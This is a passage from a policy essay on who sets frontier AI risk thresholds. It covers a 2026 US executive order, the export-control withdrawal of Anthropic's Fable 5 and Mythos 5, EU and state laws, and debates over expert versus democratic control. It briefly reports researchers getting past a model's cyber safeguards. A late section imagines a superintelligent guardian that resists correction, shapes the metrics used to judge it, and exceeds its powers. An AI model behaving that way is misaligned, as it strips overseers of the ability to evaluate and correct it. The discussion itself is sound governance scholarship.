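| Setting a risk threshold | The company, and a US intelligence chief for cyber abilities | Company policy, partly required by law; a presidential order | Company policies, but not the official threshold | The company; the president |
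| Releasing a model | The company, after a US government review that is formally voluntary | The same presidential order | The release, but not the rules of the review | The company; the president |
| Withdrawing a model | The company, the US Commerce Department or, in Europe, the European Commission | US export law; the EU AI Act | The withdrawal, and sometimes the reasons | Whoever ordered it; in some cases a court |

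Congress could change any of the American arrangements by passing a law, but it had not yet passed one on releasing frontier models.

### Company thresholds

An American company does not need permission to train a frontier model. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the European Union, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, but this rule does not let the Commission veto the training.

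A risk threshold is the level of danger at which a developer or government says a model must be withheld, restricted or made safer. The large American developers set their own. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

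Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to commit the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on. That may well be true, but Anthropic could drop the promise when it chose, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

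### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The designation therefore does not depend on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

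Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to select. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licences or permits. Trump cited no particular statute for it, and it gives nobody rights they could enforce in court. Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, so the scheme had to be voluntary.

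Officials can still pressure companies to volunteer. Tillipman (2026) notes in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the government can use its purchasing to impose the licensing requirement that the order disclaims. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much more direct method.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners working on computer defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check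 users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs an export licence. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. This letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

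It is unclear whether the law reaches this far. Lawfare's commentators found the legal basis at least plausible on its face, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called it unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this use of export law as unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, knew of no earlier case in which the government had used such law against a particular frontier model. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its options in court would have been limited anyway, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual form of judicial review.

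The reasons for the order were also hard to check because the letter gave no details. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

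Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was made without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, denied this under questioning from lawmakers. According to S&P Global, he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, and without a published evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order.

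Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that the public had been without Fable 5 for 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

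Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, warn it promptly about serious bypasses of those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Trump's order, issued four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any power to require such approval.

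In June the industry had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from an emergency. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. This would be an improvement, but the companies would again be writing the standard. Anthropic wants the rules made law, including a fair and transparent process that lets the government block unsafe releases.

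### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 returned to some of its users, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners instead of the general public. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would have to approve each customer or that it could start with only about 20 customers. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration agreed to a broad launch on about 8 July.

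No law required OpenAI to wait. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the review was voluntary "in name only" because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The evidence for pressure is circumstantial, since the article does not show that officials threatened OpenAI, but the company would hardly have needed a threat after watching a rival lose its best product two weeks earlier.

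The think tank accepts that the government may have had good reason to act against Mythos, and that another administration might have done the same. It is more worried about what a president could do under secret rules. As a hypothetical example, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee.

### The unpublished testing framework

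The administration finished the framework for these reviews around 1 August. Three days later it went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models, which only their developers control, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

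Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), says the government set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce the key documents at the end of October.

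It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly on national security grounds.
- A draft executive order from May is the only record offered on the legal authority for the framework. The government withheld it under an exemption that covers legal advice and internal deliberations.
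- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If officials published their exact tests, a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and companies often have good reasons to keep customers' names private. But it is hard to see how it would help an enemy to know which models the framework covers, or which law allows officials to help choose the partners.

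The companies under review can read these rules but voters cannot. An article posted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tests while they implemented the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised.

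### What elected legislatures have required

Legislatures have passed laws on some of the same risks. The European Parliament approved the EU AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

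The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. Most of the large developers have signed a code of practice, published in 2025, under which each company first defines its own criteria for acceptable risk and then submits them to the Commission's AI Office. Officials can challenge the criteria, which is a real check on the companies.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives companies more freedom. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set their thresholds. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. They have 30 days to publish any significant change to the framework and their reasons for it, but no official can reject the new version. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law applies to models trained with more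 than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover a dangerous model that needed less computing.

California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But California's definition only determines which risks a company must address in its framework. The law does not set a level of risk above which a release is prohibited.

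Legislators had tried to go further. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December, after she and legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and made the law much more like California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

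The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the June order builds on a December 2025 order about overriding state AI rules. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that local lawmakers in both parties had no plans to stop passing AI laws.

### The "safety co-option" argument

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that people who build AI have taken over society's decision about how much risk to accept. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk a society will tolerate. He thought that a technologist's role in a democracy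 ended with measuring the risk, and that it was a sign of autocracy when experts also decided how much was acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West believe AI companies and some safety organisations have crossed this line. Governments have not agreed on acceptable levels of risk, so these groups use their own. They justify loose standards by pointing to a race with China and to speculative threats to human existence. The paper is mainly about military uses, where loose standards could lead to civilian deaths.

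They also accuse the companies of borrowing the terms of safety engineering without its discipline. A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a given standard in a particular use. They object that Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to help set the standard itself. The company would then both choose the standard and argue that it had met it.

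Engineers often express such standards as numbers. Four common levels limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed, from once in ten times at the loosest level to once in 10,000 at the strictest. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies instead promise something like avoiding "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be. OpenAI's definition of severe harm likewise describes the size of the harm but not its probability.

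The return of Fable 5 is an example. A safety function that worked 99 per cent of the time would be on the border between the two loosest levels. The comparison is rough, because an attacker can keep trying and Anthropic thought the behaviour it was blocking was fairly harmless. Still, only Anthropic and a few officials took part in deciding that a little over 99 per cent was good enough.

The laws partly support the paper. Legislators in Europe and California require companies to manage catastrophic risks but have mostly let them decide how much risk to accept. Still, the claim that technologists "exclusively" seek to establish risk tolerances is now too strong, because European officials can challenge a company's criteria and California can fine a company for breaking its own rules. AI companies lobbied against the stricter state bills, which fits the paper's account, but elected governors,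 whom voters can hold responsible, rejected the bans.

The events of June fit Khlaaf and Myers West's argument less well, because some of the power they describe has moved from companies to the government. Officials withdrew Fable 5 and limited GPT-5.6, and both companies objected. An intelligence chief now sets the threshold for cyber abilities. This shift happened without the democratic deliberation that Khlaaf and Myers West wanted.

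They also overstate how democratic past decisions were, writing that the United States largely set its safety thresholds through "broad democratic deliberations", even during the Cold War. This may be fair for civilian nuclear power, but small groups made most decisions about nuclear weapons in secret. Even their example of a threshold for nuclear power, an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, was Starr's own recommendation. An expert can reasonably propose such a number as long as someone accountable to the public can reject it.

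The paper dismisses dangerous AI capabilities as speculative, a position that was easier to defend before Mythos. This does not weaken its central argument, because who should decide matters more if the capabilities are real.

### Delegated, alienated or private

Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make the decisions about training and set most risk thresholds. The public never held this power, so voters neither delegated it nor gave it up. Legislators can still claim some of it by passing laws, as the European Parliament has done. Until they do, the people who bear the risk have little influence over the companies. Dissatisfied customers can leave, but the victim of a cyberattack may never have been a customer.

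Elected representatives delegated authority over these models to the European Commission in a public law. They have already amended that law, and courts can review the Commission's decisions. The Commerce Department's power to withdraw a model is also delegated, if the courts would accept the department's reading of export law. Congress gave the department power over exports, probably without imagining this use of it, and can take it back. But the foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could not vote for Congress or the president.

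The American review of new models is harder to classify. Congress has not authorised anyone to approve releases, and the administration gained this influence by making requests that companies were reluctant to refuse. Voters can remove the president, so the power is not fully alienated. But it does not meet van Buuren's test for delegation, because the threshold, the framework and the list of partners are secret. Americans are better placed than British MPs were in 1947, because they know the framework exists and can sue to see it.

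Releasing an open model comes closest to a permanent loss of control. If the model proves dangerous, a government can ban it and the developer can stop offering it, but neither can recover the copies people have already downloaded. In the United States, the developer decides whether to release one, because the federal framework does not cover open models.

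## Arguments for and against leaving AI risk to experts

At the end of 2026, company staff and a few officials were making most decisions about how much AI risk to accept. Many people would leave it that way, or would hand the decisions to a better-qualified group, such as a government laboratory. Few of them would call this guardianship, but their reasons are close to the ones that officials gave for keeping nuclear policy to themselves:

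1. The danger is technical. Most voters and legislators cannot tell whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or deceive the people testing it.
2. Some details are unsafe to publish because attackers could use them.
3. Events may move faster than legislatures can.
4. One mistake may be irreversible, so society cannot learn by trial and error.

On this view, a small, well-informed group should make the decisions about at least the most dangerous systems. All four premises are at least partly true, but they may not support the conclusion.

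### Two proposals for exceptional control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general version of the argument in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been harmless or useful, but a later one may be black, which represents a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his example of "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Among billions of people, someone would do it, and no law could erase the knowledge of how to make one.

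*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes his remedy as a combination of global governance, preventive policing and surveillance of everyone. People might have to wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, and officials watching the feeds could send police or drones. In some scenarios, this system would have to exist before the dangerous technology did.

Bostrom argued only that the hypothesis might be true, and some readers take the tags as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published the paper in a policy journal, listed policy implications, and repeated the argument in a TED talk that more than 2.5 million people have watched. They add that armies, large technology firms and powerful states are the most likely to create the dangers he describes, and that they often run the surveillance too. The hypothesis is a good argument for keeping some dangerous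 technical knowledge secret and for acting before a disaster, but a poor one for trusting the people who run the surveillance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more concrete proposal in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and then to automate AI research, making a decade of progress in a year or less. He thought no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and predicted that the US government would take over the work by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, perhaps with the AI companies as contractors. Partly on democratic grounds, he preferred to have an elected government, rather than a chief executive, in command of superintelligence.

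In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But at the end of 2026 private companies were still building the leading models, and the government had instead begun to review them under rules it would not publish. This gave it some of the secrecy Aschenbrenner wanted, without the vote on funding that a state project would eventually have needed. His comparison with the Manhattan Project also conflicts with his democratic argument, because officials hid that project from most of Congress.

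### Whether technical skill settles the question

One can doubt the value of public participation without wanting unaccountable experts. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He thinks such participation isn't needed for legitimacy, duplicates existing government and takes so many resources that it creates injustices. He also calls it morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices its supporters care about. He would rather make the agencies and executives that carry out public decisions more democratic.

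His point about duplication works well for an algorithm in a welfare office, because the office already answers to a legislature. It works less well for frontier models, because no American law gives any official the job of deciding whether one is safe to release. On cost, *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper about AI in public spaces, argues that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure and should compare the cost of consultation with that of a harmful or illegitimate system. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues call eight common arguments against democratising AI misconceptions, though they accept that it may have drawbacks.

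*The urban right to AI* also proposes that residents have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work out the technical details within those limits. Residents would be much like Dahl's patient, who chooses the treatment but does not perform the operation. In practice this division is hard to maintain, because the experts would also estimate the risks. If voters will accept a 1 per cent chance of disaster, an expert who estimates 3 per cent has stopped the project and one who estimates 0.4 per cent has approved it. The specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the probability of extinction from AI by about that much.

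Cremer and Kemp make the bolder claim that democratic decisions are also more accurate. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically and in simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually better. But in that model everyone agrees on which solutions are better, so it cannot help much with a dispute about values. Members of the public also did far worse than the specialists in the same forecasting tournament. The argument from diversity seems to be a better case for including a wider range of experts than for replacing them.

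There is a good case for widening the field of experts who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. According to Cremer and Kemp, the field's main centres are mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and moral philosophers of one school dominate its senior ranks. Much of the field's best-known work relies on total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist. In a survey Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers held any form of consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes total utilitarianism.

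Their paper started an argument among effective altruists, whose movement has financed much of this research. The forum post *Technocracy vs populism* (freedomandutility, 2021) argued that when people are very unsure what is right, public opinion protects them from relying on one moral theory. Experts may also promote their own interests, and a selfish policy that suits a majority at least benefits more people than one that suits a few experts.

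A commenter called Taymon replied that the public often holds inconsistent views. In one poll, nearly 70 per cent of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change, but only a third would support an extra $100 a year in tax to help. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly warns supporters of public control against caricaturing rule by the knowledgeable, and says they should explain cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests. These are fair criticisms of government by opinion poll. The tax example mainly suggests that people should be asked about costs and benefits together, which a panel or a referendum campaign can do better than a single survey question.

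### What secrecy and speed justify

A working method for getting past a model's safeguards should stay secret for a while, and a recipe for a new pathogen should stay secret for good. But people can discuss how large a chance of an epidemic is acceptable, or who may order a company to withdraw a model, without knowing either. Cremer and Kemp doubt that American nuclear secrecy, which weakened democratic control, did much to stop the spread of the weapons. This is hard to test because nobody knows how many countries would have built a bomb if the designs had been public.

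Speed is a more serious difficulty. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may soon speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a safe way to shorten them. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

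They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which Aschenbrenner expected to move too fast for anyone to keep up with. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents wrote, which suggested that the agents could not yet do open-ended research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and its performance on tasks with answers a computer can check, where it has advanced rapidly.

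If they are right, legislatures have more time to deal with most of AI's effects than advocates of expert control assume. The main exception is misuse. A criminal with a model that finds software flaws can attack as soon as they choose a target, without the approval, training and money a hospital needs before it changes how it treats patients. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to remain widely available, so they want more effort on resilience, or society's ability to withstand harm. This could mean repairing software faster or spotting an epidemic sooner. A small central group could not do that alone, because hospitals, utilities and local governments would have to do much of the work.

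Some decisions will still have to be quick, but Cremer and Kemp are wary of how governments use the need for speed. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became the basis for much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and governments may take more powers when a response is already going badly.

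A legislature can set rules for emergencies in advance without taking part in the response. Firefighters may break down a door without asking for a vote because the public has already settled when they may do it and who hears complaints afterwards. A legislature could likewise specify who may withdraw an AI model, on what evidence, and how many days the order may stand before a court or the legislature must review it.

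### How much risk is worth taking

The risk of an irreversible mistake is a good reason to be careful. But the decision about how careful to be cannot be purely technical, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose that success with a new AI system is worth *B*, that a catastrophe would cost *L*, and that the chance of catastrophe is *p*. Someone who judges by expected value should go ahead if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which is the same as saying that

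*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The table shows how this limit depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good success would be. The last column gives the expected value of going ahead when everyone agrees the risk is 2 per cent.

| Size of the loss | Highest acceptable risk | Expected value at a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = *B* | 50% | +0.96*B* |
| *L* = 20*B* | 4.8% | +0.58*B* |
| *L* = 100*B* | 1.0% | −1.02*B* |
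| *L* = 1,000*B* | 0.1% | −19.02*B* |

Two people who agree on the 2 per cent figure can therefore reach opposite decisions. If one puts the loss at 20 times the benefit and the other at 100 times, the first should go ahead and the second should stop. More research into the system might change the figure, but it would not show which of them had valued human extinction, or a cure for cancer, correctly.

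Experts who do this kind of calculation get very different answers. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since some 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it then raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *p* is the risk that everyone dies. This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent, because success would add 1,360 years to the average person's remaining life and catastrophe would take away only 40.

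The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years, it would fall to 33 per cent. If people valued each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the original 97 per cent would fall to about 44 per cent. Bostrom does not present the simple model as a complete policy. Once he allows for progress in safety research, he often recommends moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly before full use. He also deliberately counts only people who already exist, so the calculation ignores the generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom became known partly for arguing that those generations matter enormously. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that the new paper came as something of a shock and calls its position abhorrent.

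Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They ask what a benevolent planner would do on humanity's behalf, and find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If the risk could not be reduced to zero, the planner might prefer not to build transformative AI at all. This result reverses only if extra wealth can keep making people better off without limit, and economists have no special authority on whether it can.

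Older industries have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear industry accepts a yearly chance of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only one in a billion for an accident that kills 1,000. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but must be 10,000 times less likely. If only expected deaths mattered, 100 times less likely would be enough, so the rule includes a judgment that one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths.

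Physicists faced this question around 2000, when some people feared that a new particle collider might produce matter that would destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objected that the acceptable risk depended on the personal standards of the scientists whom the experiment's organizers chose to consult. Those standards might not match general opinion, or even that of risk specialists.

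Cremer and Kemp want recommendations on such risks to go before citizens' assemblies and then the wider public, partly because they expect voters to be more cautious than their governments. As evidence they cite surveys showing little support for using nuclear weapons. Surveys about a war with Iran found much more support, but the victims in those scenarios were foreigners, and voters have more reason to fear an AI disaster that would kill them too. But self-interest will not make everyone cautious. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone with five years to live should accept any risk up to 99.6 per cent, while a parent of small children might refuse a risk of 1 per cent.

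Any public decision would thus overrule many people. Masley warns in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that appeals to democracy can become a way of pushing a majority's values on everyone else. That is a good reason to let people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, but it cannot justify letting experts decide what chance of extinction is acceptable. Everyone would face the same risk, and an even smaller group would be choosing it for them.

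### Whether developers have the virtue of guardians

Dahl's guardians would also need virtue. AI developers may be as decent as anyone else, but their position makes it hard to put the common good first.

AI executives stand to gain more from success than ordinary people do. If catastrophe would be 100 times as bad for an ordinary person as success would be good, that person would stop at a risk of about 1 per cent. An executive who would lose just as much but gain five times as much has a ratio of 20 to 1, and would accept a risk of nearly 5 per cent without feeling reckless.

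Rivalry further raises the risk a company will accept. Suppose a company thinks that its own launch carries a 3 per cent risk of disaster and that a competitor's would carry 5 per cent. If the competitor is certain to launch, going first seems to make the world safer, even if the public would accept no more than 1 per cent. The competitor may be thinking the same thing, and Aschenbrenner reasoned similarly about China. The weak step is the assumption that the rival will go ahead whatever happens, which a company has strong financial reasons to believe. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for dropping its promise to pause alone, and OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's dangerous release. In both cases, what the company owes the public depends partly on its competitors, though neither fact shows bad character.

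Conscience inside the companies is a limited safeguard, because developers who fear their own work either keep building it or resign and are replaced. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) mentions employees of an AI company who posted gloomy messages in September about AI extinguishing human life. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight lawsuits against AI companies and is hardly neutral, but nobody disputes that some developers are frightened of what they are building.

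Independent researchers have fewer commercial motives but still face pressure. Cremer and Kemp note that a few very rich donors support much of the research on existential risk. One foundation had given $196 million for work on AI risk by the end of 2021. Donors therefore have far more influence than voters over which dangers get attention, though this does not show that the research is biased.

### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

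Secrecy, speed, technical difficulty and a small number of decision-makers all helped put nuclear weapons under the control of a few people. AI has these features to varying degrees.

AI is much less secret than nuclear weapons. The public can use many of the leading models, and outsiders can test them, which is how Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5. Nobody outside the government could test a warhead that way. But companies keep their methods and unreleased models to themselves, and the American rules for reviewing new models are as closed to the public as many nuclear papers were.

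Decisions about AI are also slower. A president may have minutes to respond to a missile warning, while companies take months to train a model and usually choose when to release it. Even the order to withdraw Fable 5 came three days after its release. This could change if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, which is one reason to settle the rules beforehand.

The leaders of a handful of companies make the most important choices about AI. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, argues that the industry's vision of AI tends to concentrate decisions in an "engineering elite". Growiec and Prettner expect stronger concentration later, because a successful program can be copied perfectly and run on as much hardware as is available. AI could also have too many decision-makers, because anyone with a powerful open model can misuse it, whereas nuclear weapons can't be downloaded.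 Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario illustrates this danger, and fear of it may push governments towards tighter control by fewer people.

AI is at least as technical as nuclear weapons, but its experts know less about the basic danger. Physicists in 1950 could predict fairly accurately what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, whereas AI specialists still disagree about whether their systems could cause human extinction. This disagreement weakens their claim to decide for everyone else. Ordinary people also have some direct experience of AI, though everyday use teaches them little about dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could design a virus.

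### A machine as guardian

Dahl assumed that guardians would be human, and much of his case against guardianship depends on human limits. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no group of people could have. If it did, the case against guardianship would have to rest on the remaining arguments.

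Rost imagines a fairly modest version, in which the machine would have authority over one specified matter, such as monitoring existential risks or checking compliance with treaties. Elected governments would keep authority over everything else, could suspend or dissolve the machine's role, and would have to renew it periodically, so on paper the machine's authority would be delegated. Rost also assumes that the machine at least tries to do its job, which sets aside the unsolved problem of making sure that it does.

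The paper tests the arrangement against six requirements:

- legitimacy, so that citizens can judge the reasons for decisions
- accountability for performance
- corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the machine or shut it down
- non-domination, so that people have the power to contest what it does
- firm limits on its authority
- resilience if it fails

It finds deep problems with four of them. Better institutions might help with two, because courts could police the limits of the machine's authority, and several machines could check one another so that no single failure would be disastrous. Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. Accountability and corrigibility depend more on technical progress, although nobody has shown how to make a system correctable if it is clever enough to resist.

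Legislators can oversee central bankers who know more about money than they do. A legislator with a few staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and help to replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work, but all of them require overseers who can judge the bank's performance. The checks would all fail together if the overseers had to judge a machine whose reasoning no human could follow.

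Rost considers the best argument for such a guardian to be that people could judge the machine purely by its results, which might seem to avoid this problem. Patients trust medicines they don't understand because they can see who recovers. But a superintelligence could influence the measures people used to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still tracked anything people cared about.

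The machine's authority would probably also grow. Legislatures might hand over new subjects because it had done well with the old ones. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers successfully, and few people would then want to punish it. Many problems also have no clear boundary. Rome appointed dictators for at most six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with the emergency and resigned after sixteen days. But he was only a man, and other Romans could have stopped him if he had tried to stay. A vote to renew the machine's authority would mean little if nobody could judge its work or safely switch it off. The public would then have given up its authority rather than delegated it, even though the formal procedures remained.

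One might object that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a machine that no human can understand. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which suggests the result was not fixed in advance. That is a reasonable defence, but someone who cares only about outcomes could still ask why a government that prevents wars must also be understandable.

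Estlund's objection that being right does not make anyone the boss would apply to a machine as much as to a strategist. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Donahue accepts that the common objections to rule by the knowledgeable may not apply to AI, but argues that rule by AI would deny peoples the chance to achieve anything moral together. This is close to Dahl's view that citizens become morally responsible by governing themselves. A country would achieve something of this kind if it abolished its nuclear weapons because its citizens had come to think them wrong, but not if it was only following a machine's instructions.

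## Proposals for public control of AI risk

If neither experts nor machines should have the final say about AI risk, the public needs a practical way to have it. AI companies ran several of the first experiments, starting in 2023. Universities, local governments and campaigners have since tried other methods, including citizens' assemblies and local ballots.

### Company consultations

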